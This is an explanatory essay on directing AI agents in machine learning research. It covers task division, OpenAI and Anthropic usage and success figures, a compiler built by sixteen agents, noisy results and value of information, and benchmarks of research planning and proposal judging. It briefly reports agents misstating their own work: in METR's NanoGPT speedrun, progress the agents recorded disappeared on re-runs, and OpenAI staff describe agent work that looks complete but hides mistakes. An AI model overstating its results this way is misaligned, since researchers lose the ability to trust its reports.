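Another approach is to give agents a task that is already split into steps and see how much they improve. *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization* (2026) tested agents that make scientific images by operating a computer through its screen. They did poorly on full tasks and much better when they received the work one step at a time. The researchers concluded that the agents' main weakness was planning several steps ahead rather than reading the screen. But an agent has fewer chances to go wrong in a shorter task, so some of the improvement might have come from the length of each step.

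Having humans roughly divide the work also helped the agents in Anthropic's study of automated researchers. None of these comparisons had the same executors carry out both a complete human plan and a complete model plan for a machine learning project, which is the comparison the lead would most like to see.

### How the splits fail

Plans written by models can contain overlapping units. Anthropic's lead agent once gave its subagents a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits.

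A missing unit is harder to notice, because no executor returns a bad result for work that nobody assigned. Anthropic found that vague instructions also left such gaps. In the filter project, a model might assign every training run but omit the check for test questions in the new filter's text. All the runs could then finish without errors and still give the lead a misleading score.

Some plans stay the same even when the evidence changes. A fixed list includes no step for revising it, and Anthropic's lead agent can't revise its plan until a round ends. AiScientist has more chances to revise, but its orchestrator works from summaries. If a specialist leaves a surprising result out of its summary, the orchestrator may never open the log that contains the result.

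Finally, parts can pass their own checks but fail when combined. The category closest to this in Kim and colleagues' work is coordination failure, which includes misread messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents working from different versions of the same information. Its rate was 1.8% in teams with an orchestrator and 12.4% in teams that also let agents message one another directly. These figures don't show how often the parts were sound on their own. To find out, researchers would have to test each part alone and then the combination, as the lead has to do with her filter and training recipe.

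An orchestrator can introduce these problems, but it can also catch other mistakes. Single agents lost track of something they had already established at a rate of 16% to 25%, compared with 8% for teams with an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the orchestrator combining results.

### What the lead can let a model divide

An orchestrator is a good choice for labelling the pages that the filter removed, since a poor division would waste little. Using one for the filter, recipe and evaluations, which depend on each other, is riskier because a bad plan could waste expensive training runs.

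The lead can still ask a model to draft a plan for that block before she shows it her own. Suppose the draft includes a search for test questions in the new text, which she had forgotten, but assigns the filter and the recipe to two agents that never compare results. She can add the search to her plan and handle the link between the filter and the recipe herself. The draft takes a few minutes, and it may reveal a gap in her plan that could otherwise waste a training run.

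If she then lets an orchestrator manage the runs, she should decide when it has to reconsider the plan. For example, after the first pair of small models has been trained, the orchestrator could list every remaining unit and note whether the new result changes that unit. She would read the list before any of the 7-billion-parameter models start training.

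## Directing many coding agents at once

Inside AI companies, people usually keep control of the plan and have several agents carry it out at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both published internal figures on this in 2026. These figures are the most detailed public records of people directing agents on real machine learning research, although each company measured its own staff and models.

### How much work OpenAI's researchers hand over

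OpenAI published its first figures in September. In mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to OpenAI's second report in November. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents were by then running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That figure is per calendar day, so we can't compare it directly with September's 3.1. If researchers worked five days in seven, it would be about 8 per working day.

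More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at the same time, and over a tenth ran at least 16. In September, OpenAI measured each person's daily peak and counted subagents, so someone could reach four by starting one agent that started three more. Running agents in parallel is less common among Codex users in general. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that a little over 10% of them manage three or more agents at once at some point in a week.

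In January, most of the agents' output in OpenAI's research organization was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown noticeably, while high-level planning was still a minimal share. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But OpenAI's computing power had grown too, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

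### How often the agents succeed

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its chart of success over time also left out points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. A task could count as a success even if a person had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had involved at least one human intervention.

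The November report covers tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. As Naam notes, OpenAI had updated its method since September, so the figures in the two reports don't form a single series.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can distort a success rate considerably. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks probably include many of those that most resemble research, because an explanation of an odd result may take weeks to confirm, whereas it is clear whether a crashed job runs again.

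OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could matter a lot because success varies so much between kinds of work. In a hypothetical case, agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 45% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate rises from 26% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who come to trust their agents may also give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI could separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks by running each new model on the same set of old tasks.

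The table combines November figures from OpenAI's report with other figures from the same report cited in the Russian article and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broader categories than the rest, so the rows may overlap.

| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
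| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

When deciding what to delegate, a planner should consider how much damage a failure would do as well as these percentages. If an agent writes serving code that fails its tests, the code can be discarded and rewritten, but an agent that misses a diverging loss at two in the morning may waste a night of computing on thousands of processors. The research lead in the web-text filter example could let agents watch her small runs, but for the large run she would also need an automatic alarm, because 79% isn't good enough on its own.

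### Who supplied the ideas

For the November report, OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named as central, though models had helped to implement them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

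These are recollections from people with a stake in the answer, and it is hard to divide the credit for an idea that came out of a long conversation. The researchers also named only ideas that made it into a model. The second case is still informative because an executor changed the idea it was supposed to carry out, and the change made the difference. A brief that forbids every departure from the plan would have prevented that change.

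OpenAI's researchers mostly thought they were still better than agents at choosing promising directions, though one pretraining researcher had no confidence that this would last. Some complained that agents produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, divides his own work similarly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that he hadn't used autocomplete until about a year earlier, but AI now does experiments over a weekend that used to take him a week of coding. He still wouldn't let AI "take the reins and design the whole thing".

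The people who use the agents still value them. In a survey of 101 members of the research organization, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a separate question about staff, the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. These trades were hypothetical, and the answers don't separate the loss of the agents from the loss of the habits and tools that the teams had built around them.

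### Anthropic's figures on code and output

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The introduction to the essay that reports this figure gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. The two comparisons can't be quite the same, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

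In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

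Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organization, shows why much faster coding need not produce equally fast projects. If a share f of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k)

If coding takes up 60% of an engineer's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only 2.1 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that to 2.5. To make the whole job four times as fast, the eightfold speedup would have to apply to about 86% of the work.

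After an 11-week review inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae, which reports the review second-hand, says METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, far less than the figures for code or for people's own estimates of their output. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He also says Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

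Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work AI does rather than how fast the work goes. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. This definition is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Claude led 26% of the work in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Another of Anthropic's measures also relies on Claude, which judges whether a coding session succeeded without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. This doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are better than OpenAI's, because the companies used different tasks, judges and definitions of success.

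### What outside studies measured

METR's 2025 randomized trial is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows why developers' estimates of their own speed need checking. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. They used early-2025 tools, before most developers had begun to run several agents at once.

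In February 2026, METR published results from a follow-up. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. It was also hard to measure the time spent on one task when a developer had several agents working on different things.

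The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether extra code reaches users. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). A release needs decisions, testing and integration as well as code, so the smaller rise in releases is roughly what Amdahl's law would predict. Downloads depend on what people want, which more code doesn't necessarily change.

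Neither study covers frontier machine learning research, but they suggest that a planner should judge whether ten agents are helping by counting settled decisions instead of merged code or hours of agent time.

### A compiler built by sixteen agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how sixteen agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The project took about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux, the core of a widely used operating system.

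Each agent chose its own problem, without an orchestrator to divide the work, and claimed it by adding a small file to a shared folder so that two agents wouldn't pick the same one. When it finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and removed the file. This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each failing test was a task that could be delegated to one agent, and the test itself could check the result.

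This division of work failed when the agents started compiling Linux, which was effectively one large test. All sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler. The agents compiled a random selection of the Linux files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the result worked, the fault wasn't in the selected files, and if it failed, the agents could narrow the selection down. This let different agents look for different bugs in different files.

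Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so Carlini's agents also needed a way to find those pairs. The lead's filter and training recipe can fail together in the same way, but the agents could test each new combination with little compute.

Carlini did much of the planning himself. He chose the project, designed the tests and worked out how to proceed when the agents got stuck. He stresses that the tests have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter checks on every change. The compiler also had faults that had little effect on its test results. For example, the code it produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off.

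Anthropic's standard speed test shows how well agents do when the goal and the checks are fixed in advance. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run faster without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

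Research rarely comes with tests like these, because writing them would require knowing the answer. Carlini's agents could use GCC as a reference for correct output on any file. The lead has no such reference, because nobody has trained a large model with the new filter that she could compare with her small ones. Her results are noisy too, so a single run can't give a filter a clear pass or fail, as a test can for a compiler. A surprising result may also show that she should have used different tests.

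Some parts of her project do have a known answer. Agents can rewrite the data pipeline to run faster and compare every page of output with the old version's. They can also check a new training setup by reproducing the old baseline score. She can spread this work across many agents with little supervision and spend her own time on the comparison that has no known answer.

### What good direction involves

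Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Agentic Researcher* how they direct agents on mathematics and machine learning projects. The researcher first supplies a question with criteria for judging the answer, the tools and data, and any earlier work, including failed approaches. The agent asks about whatever is unclear and writes a plan. Once the researcher approves the plan, the agent runs experiments without waiting for permission between them, and keeps a report and a task list that the researcher inspects from time to time. The longest session ran for more than 20 hours.

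They found that an agent may stay on an unproductive path for too long, especially when the plan lacks detail. Their standing instructions therefore require agents to run quick sanity checks before full tests and to change only one variable per experiment. Changing one variable at a time would hide an interaction like the one between the lead's filter and recipe, so she would have to ask for the combined test herself.

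Coding agents don't always need detailed instructions. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. In about two hours, Claude tried one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. This was enough because Claude could check whether a job still crashed. A planner needs to write much more when the agent has no such way to check its work.

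Many people who direct agents also seem to save their instructions. Johnston and colleagues report that 26.6% of Codex users use "skills", which are shareable instructions for complex workflows. Coworkers can reuse and correct these instructions.

This is thin evidence about who directs agents well. Zimmer and colleagues draw on their own experience and don't compare their method with another. According to OpenAI's figures, use grew 105% in a month at the 90th percentile and 62% at the median, but a researcher can spend $23,000 a day by delegating well or by failing repeatedly. Pachocki says the tools' usefulness depends on the person and the task. The accounts overlap mainly on what people still do themselves: choose the goal, decide how to judge the answer and notice when an approach isn't working.

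### When review becomes the limit

Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once its engineers began to produce more code. The company now has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that caused past incidents on claude.ai.

The problem extends beyond code. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. TechRadar reports that assignments at OpenAI can look complete but contain mistakes that take substantial work to correct.

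Suppose the lead can spend four hours a day on review and each attempt takes her half an hour to review, so she can review eight attempts a day. An agent that takes two hours per attempt returns four in an eight-hour day, so two agents are enough to fill her review time. All ten agents would return 40 attempts a day, which would take her 20 hours to review.

Automated checks save her less time than she might expect. If 55% of the attempts are sound, 18 of the 40 are failures. A check that catches half of those leaves her 31 attempts to read, which takes 15.5 hours. She spends most of her time confirming sound work, so filtering out failures can't save much of it. To save more, she would need a check good enough to let her accept some results without reading them closely, such as the comparison with the old pipeline's output.

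She can still keep ten agents busy if most of them do work that gives her little to read. A training run, for example, may last for days and produce one set of scores. She could sensibly put two agents on code she has to read and the other eight on labelling pages, watching runs and rewriting software whose correct output she already knows.

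## Reading unclear results and choosing the next experiment

The research lead in the web-text filter example now has scores from her first pair of small models. The model trained with the new filter scored 50.4, and the one trained with the hand-written rules scored 50.0. She had asked for a gain of at least one point. The new filter may be slightly better, or the two may be equally good and the difference due to luck.

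### Why a null result is hard to read

A null result is one in which a change makes no clear difference. In machine learning, it has at least five possible explanations:

- The idea is wrong.
- The code has a bug, so the model never received the change.
- Poor tuning hides the benefit, for example because the new data needs a different learning rate.
- The model is too small to benefit.
- Scores vary so much between runs that a real gain gets lost.

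Bugs are easy to miss because a faulty training program often doesn't crash. A network will learn from whatever text it receives, so a model trained on the wrong files can still get a plausible score. The lead should therefore start with the quickest checks, several of which need no computing.

| Check | What it tests | Cost in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two settings files, and read some of the text each model trained on | Bug | 0 |
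| Confirm that the rules model scores about 50, as expected | Bug in the shared setup | 0 |
| Use old repeated runs to estimate how much scores vary | Noise | 0 |
| Train one model on deliberately damaged text and see whether its score falls | Whether the tests can detect bad data | 500 |
| Try two other learning rates with each filter | Tuning | 2,000 |
| Train three more small pairs | Noise | 3,000 |
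| Train one pair of 7-billion-parameter models | Scale | 7,000 |

No single check shows that the idea is wrong. That explanation becomes more likely as she rules out the others, but even then it applies only to the sizes she tested. The damaged-text run is worth doing because a null result means little if the tests can't detect even a large difference in data quality. When she checks the tuning, she needs to give both filters the same number of attempts. If she tried six learning rates with the new filter and one with the old rules, the new filter would have six chances to score well by luck.

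### How much a lead of 0.4 points tells her

Each training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the text. Suppose the scores of small models that differ only in their seeds have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The difference between two models' scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42 points. If the filters were equally good, the new one would still lead by 0.4 points or more about one time in six.

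The lead wants to compare two explanations, that the filter has no effect and that it has a true gain of g points. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and n pairs show an average lead of d, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of a gain afterwards = odds before × exp(n·g·(2d − g) ÷ 4σ²)

Before the experiment, she put the probability of a true gain of 0.4 at 30%, which is odds of 0.43. One pair with a lead of 0.4 multiplies the odds by 1.56, which raises the probability to about 40%. Four pairs with the same average lead multiply the original odds by 5.9, which raises the probability to about 72%. The table also compares "no effect" with the one-point gain she had hoped for, again starting from 30%.

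| Pairs with an average lead of 0.4 | Probability of a true gain of 0.4 | Probability of a true gain of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 72% | 4% |
| 8 | 94% | 0.5% |

These runs make a small gain more believable and the larger one very unlikely. The middle column is also the best case for the filter, because she chose a gain that exactly matches the result. She can't assume that the lead will stay at 0.4 as she adds pairs. If the filter has no effect, the average will tend to shrink.

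Noise causes more trouble when a team tries many versions and keeps the best. Suppose the lead tests ten filters, none of which has any effect, with one pair of models for each. On average, the best of the ten will appear to help by about 0.65 points.

Something similar happened when METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in the shortest time. METR tested agents on six models, spending up to $10,000 per agent run, and told them all to confirm promising changes with eight runs. When an agent reported progress, METR re-ran its final program at least 40 times. The progress recorded by the agents on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in these re-runs.

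Fresh runs correct the problem because nobody used them to pick the winner. If the lead chooses a version of the filter because it did well in one pair, she should leave that pair out when she estimates the version's gain.

### Whether another run could change the decision

In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt argued that some sciences advance faster than others because their researchers work more systematically. These researchers list several rival explanations, find an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one, run it carefully, and repeat the process with whatever remains. Platt's method helps researchers avoid experiments whose results would fit every explanation. But a noisy training run rarely rules anything out completely, and the lead also has to consider what each run costs and whether its result matters to her decision.

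The value of information is how much a result is expected to improve a decision, before subtracting the cost of getting it. If the lead would make the same choice whatever an experiment showed, this value is zero, even if she would learn something from it.

Suppose that adopting a filter that helps the large run is worth 1 million GPU-hours, or 5% of that run, and that adopting one that doesn't help would cost the same. She should then switch only if the chance that it helps is above 50%. She thinks this chance is 40% if the small gain is real and 10% if it isn't. After one pair, the small gain has a 40% chance of being real, so the chance that the filter helps the large run is:

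0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%

Running more small pairs can't justify switching, because even proving the small gain would only raise the chance to 40%, and she would still keep the old rules at that chance.

A pair of 7-billion-parameter models could change her mind. Suppose it would show a clear lead 80% of the time if the filter helps the large run, and 10% of the time if it doesn't. After a clear lead, the chance that the filter helps would be 69%, and she would switch. The value of running the pair is the expected benefit of switching correctly minus the expected loss from switching wrongly:

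(0.22 × 0.8 − 0.78 × 0.1) × 1,000,000 = 98,000 GPU-hours

The pair takes 7,000 GPU-hours, so it is worth running even if her guesses are somewhat wrong, but there is a limit to how wrong they can be. If the chance that the filter helps were 11% or less before the larger pair, a clear lead wouldn't raise it above 50%, and running the pair would be useless.

More small pairs could still save compute by showing that she doesn't need the larger pair. Three more would use 3,000 GPU-hours. If they settled the question completely, she would have a 60% chance of being able to skip the larger pair, which would save 4,200 GPU-hours on average. Real results would be less conclusive, so she would gain little and lose some of her four weeks.

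This conflicts with her stopping rule, which requires an average lead of at least one point after three small pairs. The next two pairs would have to average 1.3 points to pass. Her guesses about the larger pair could also be the kind of excuse the rule was meant to prevent. If the larger pair can finish before the dataset freeze, one exception is reasonable, provided she records it and decides beforehand what counts as a clear lead. If the larger pair doesn't show a clear lead, she should stop.

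### Anthropic's test of next steps

Anthropic tested whether its models could make this kind of choice in real research. It used coding sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. In each of 129 sessions or parts of sessions, it identified a moment when the researcher took a detour. Several Claude models saw only the work before the detour and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

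Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, the margin of error on the 64% figure is about eight percentage points.

These figures don't show that Mythos Preview chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time on detours and 20% on strong moves, it would win more than half the time overall only if detours made up more than 68% of all such moments. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, because both were tested on the same moments.

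The second set also shows that the judge doesn't always favour Claude's suggestions, but it can't rule out a smaller bias. The judge also had evidence that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but no such evidence about the models' suggestions, because nobody carried them out. Some of them might have led to detours too. Anthropic could test this by restarting a sample of sessions from the same point, following each suggestion several times and comparing the results.

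The models in the test were also told when to reconsider. A planner in the middle of a project has to notice when to do so herself. In shadow evaluations, which use the questions of unpublished human studies, agents failed to backtrack from approaches that weren't working.

### Predicting which idea will work better

A planner could skip some experiments if she could predict their results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of ideas from conference papers. A model read descriptions of two methods with the same goal and predicted which would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 pairs and given a tool for finding relevant earlier papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Frontier models without this training did no better than guessing, even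 with the same tool.

The comparison with people was much smaller. Five experts voted on each of 45 pairs from language research. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, reached only 60%. The experts worked from summaries and spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, so the comparison tested quick judgments and is weak evidence of how well a researcher would judge after months of work on a problem.

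Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs in which one idea was new and unpublished. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of these ideas. The system was right on 21 pairs (63.6%), but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar results with a much smaller model. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on pairs of methods from benchmark leaderboards, was right on 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The best version reached 67.5% on a test set from Wen and colleagues. Outside language research, no version reached 50%.

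That last result is still better than guessing. Both teams asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two ideas, and counted an answer as wrong if it changed, so a model that picked at random each time would score 25%. But the version that did best on both outside tests often gave superficial reasons for its choices, such as that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. The lead couldn't rely on such an explanation to find out what might be wrong with her filter.

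A prediction that is right 64% of the time multiplies the odds by about 1.8, slightly more than her first pair of small models did, and it takes almost no compute. She could use a prediction to set her starting probability of 30%, or to decide which of several filters to test first. But both teams trained their models on published methods, and published descriptions may leave out local facts that matter, such as how often the large run would repeat each page.

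### Trying different ideas

Since predictions are often wrong, a planner can also spread her budget across ideas that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) studied this using 11,000 attempts by agents at the 75 competitions in the full MLE-bench. It measured how varied the types of model were that each agent planned to train in its first five ideas. The measure was entropy, which is zero if an agent always plans the same type and grows as its plans spread more evenly over more types.

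Agents with more varied ideas won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. But the stronger language models also had more varied ideas, so the correlation could partly reflect their general ability. Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore used a single model, DeepSeek R1, to compare the usual agents with agents instructed to produce similar ideas on the 22 competitions in MLE-Bench Lite. With those instructions, the share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

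About half of this drop came from two competitions. In both, the agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the same model, T5, and running out of time. The usual agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to fall back on. Variety helped them find an idea they could get working, which is different from finding a better idea. Agents that are better at coding might gain less from variety.

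*FML-bench* (2025) also found that among agents using the same language model, the more exploratory ones tended to do better. When the agent software stayed the same and the language model changed, how widely the agents explored didn't determine which did better.

Five cutoffs for the same quality score are mostly variations on one idea. If the score is bad at recognising worked solutions in mathematics, all five will probably fail. The lead would learn more by testing two cutoffs and a filter that judges pages in another way.

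### Why automated search stalls

Agents can test ideas day and night, so it might seem that enough runs would eventually replace a good researcher. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this may not happen. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while a person can reach the whole tree. If λ is the share of improvements within the agent's reach, then:

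share left to find = λ·e^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)·e^(−h)

h and a are the amounts of human and agent effort, each multiplied by how quickly that effort finds improvements. Agent effort appears only in the first term, so the agent cannot reduce the remaining share below 1 − λ without human help.

Suppose an agent can reach 40% of the possible improvements, and each run finds three-quarters of the reachable ones that are left. The first run finds 30% of all the improvements, the second 7.5% and the third 1.9%. If a person could find a tenth of all the remaining improvements for the price of one run, the second run would still be slightly better value than the person, but the third would be much worse. No number of runs would find more than 40%. So if an agent does a week's worth of human work in one run, we shouldn't expect two runs to do two weeks' worth.

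Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of how much the agents could do in March 2026 range from about a week of professional work to about a month. The two also cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. It found about 20 that worked together and gave an improvement of about 11%. Most were small adjustments, and some were changes to the random seed, which are unlikely to help train a different model.

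METR's speedrun results fit the model fairly well. When METR re-tested the agents' changes, Claude Opus 4.8's saved about 1.5% of the training time and GPT-5.5's saved about 1%. The human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% saved. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, mostly by recombining a few settings, and the contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

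METR also estimated the budget at which a person would have made as much progress as the agent: $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, assuming that a 1% improvement takes $2,500 of human work. If it takes only $1,000 of human work, those budgets fall to $120 and $160. The newer models kept improving as METR spent more, but each further gain of the same size cost roughly twice as much.

The apple-picking model assumes a limit on what agents can reach and shows what would follow from it. It therefore can't establish that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas, which is what Iyer takes it to imply in *Does AI speed up research?* A better agent could reach higher, and people can also bring new improvements within reach. For example, once two agent runs have tuned the cutoff of the lead's filter, she will probably get more from a third if she first reads the removed pages herself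 and gives the agent a new kind of filter to work on.

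## Testing planning skill separately from execution

The agents in METR's speedrun test received a fixed goal and an exact way to measure progress, but the research lead in the web-text filter example had to work out both herself. A test of whether a model could do her job therefore has to leave some of that work to the model. It also has to distinguish failures caused by bad plans from those caused by bad code, because either can ruin a project.

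### What four benchmarks decide in advance

The table shows what the testers settle before the model starts. Kaggle, in the first row, is a website that runs machine learning competitions.

| Benchmark | Question | Metric | Boundary | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Build a model for one of 75 Kaggle competitions | The competition's own score, compared with human entrants | The competition's data and task | A time limit |
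| RE-Bench | Solve one of seven research engineering problems | An automatic score | A prepared software environment | A time limit |
| PaperBench | Reproduce a given machine learning paper | Points out of 100 | The paper, without its original code | The paper's own results |
| Anthropic's speed test | Make given training code run faster | Speedup over the starting code | The code must still pass correctness checks | None, since a faster program always scores higher |

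In all four, the testers frame the problem. The model still chooses which approaches to try and when to abandon one, so a long attempt involves some planning. But the final score depends on both those choices and the quality of the code. The models that raised the speedup on Anthropic's speed test from threefold to 52-fold may have had better ideas about which parts of the program were slow, written better code or tried more things, and we can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

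Some parts of research don't fit this format. An agent can't improve a score step by step until someone has chosen which hypotheses to test and what evidence would settle the question, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Researchers have tried several ways to test these skills separately from the model's ability to write code.

### Judging research proposals

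The easiest way to test planning skill separately from execution is to show a model two research proposals and ask which is better. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals could be included in the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model is right if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher.

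Before any discussion, two researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after a discussion, and to an estimated 77% on the benchmark's pairs. The 77% is the human score that models have to match, but it comes from pairs with a clear favourite. Researchers would probably agree less often about the proposals a planner normally has to choose between.

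Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and every other model was within the range that guessing would produce. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, guessing gives scores with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so if all 19 models compared had guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is one sign that it did more than guess.

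Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the pairs that shared one, but that is a gain of about three pairs out of only 18. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

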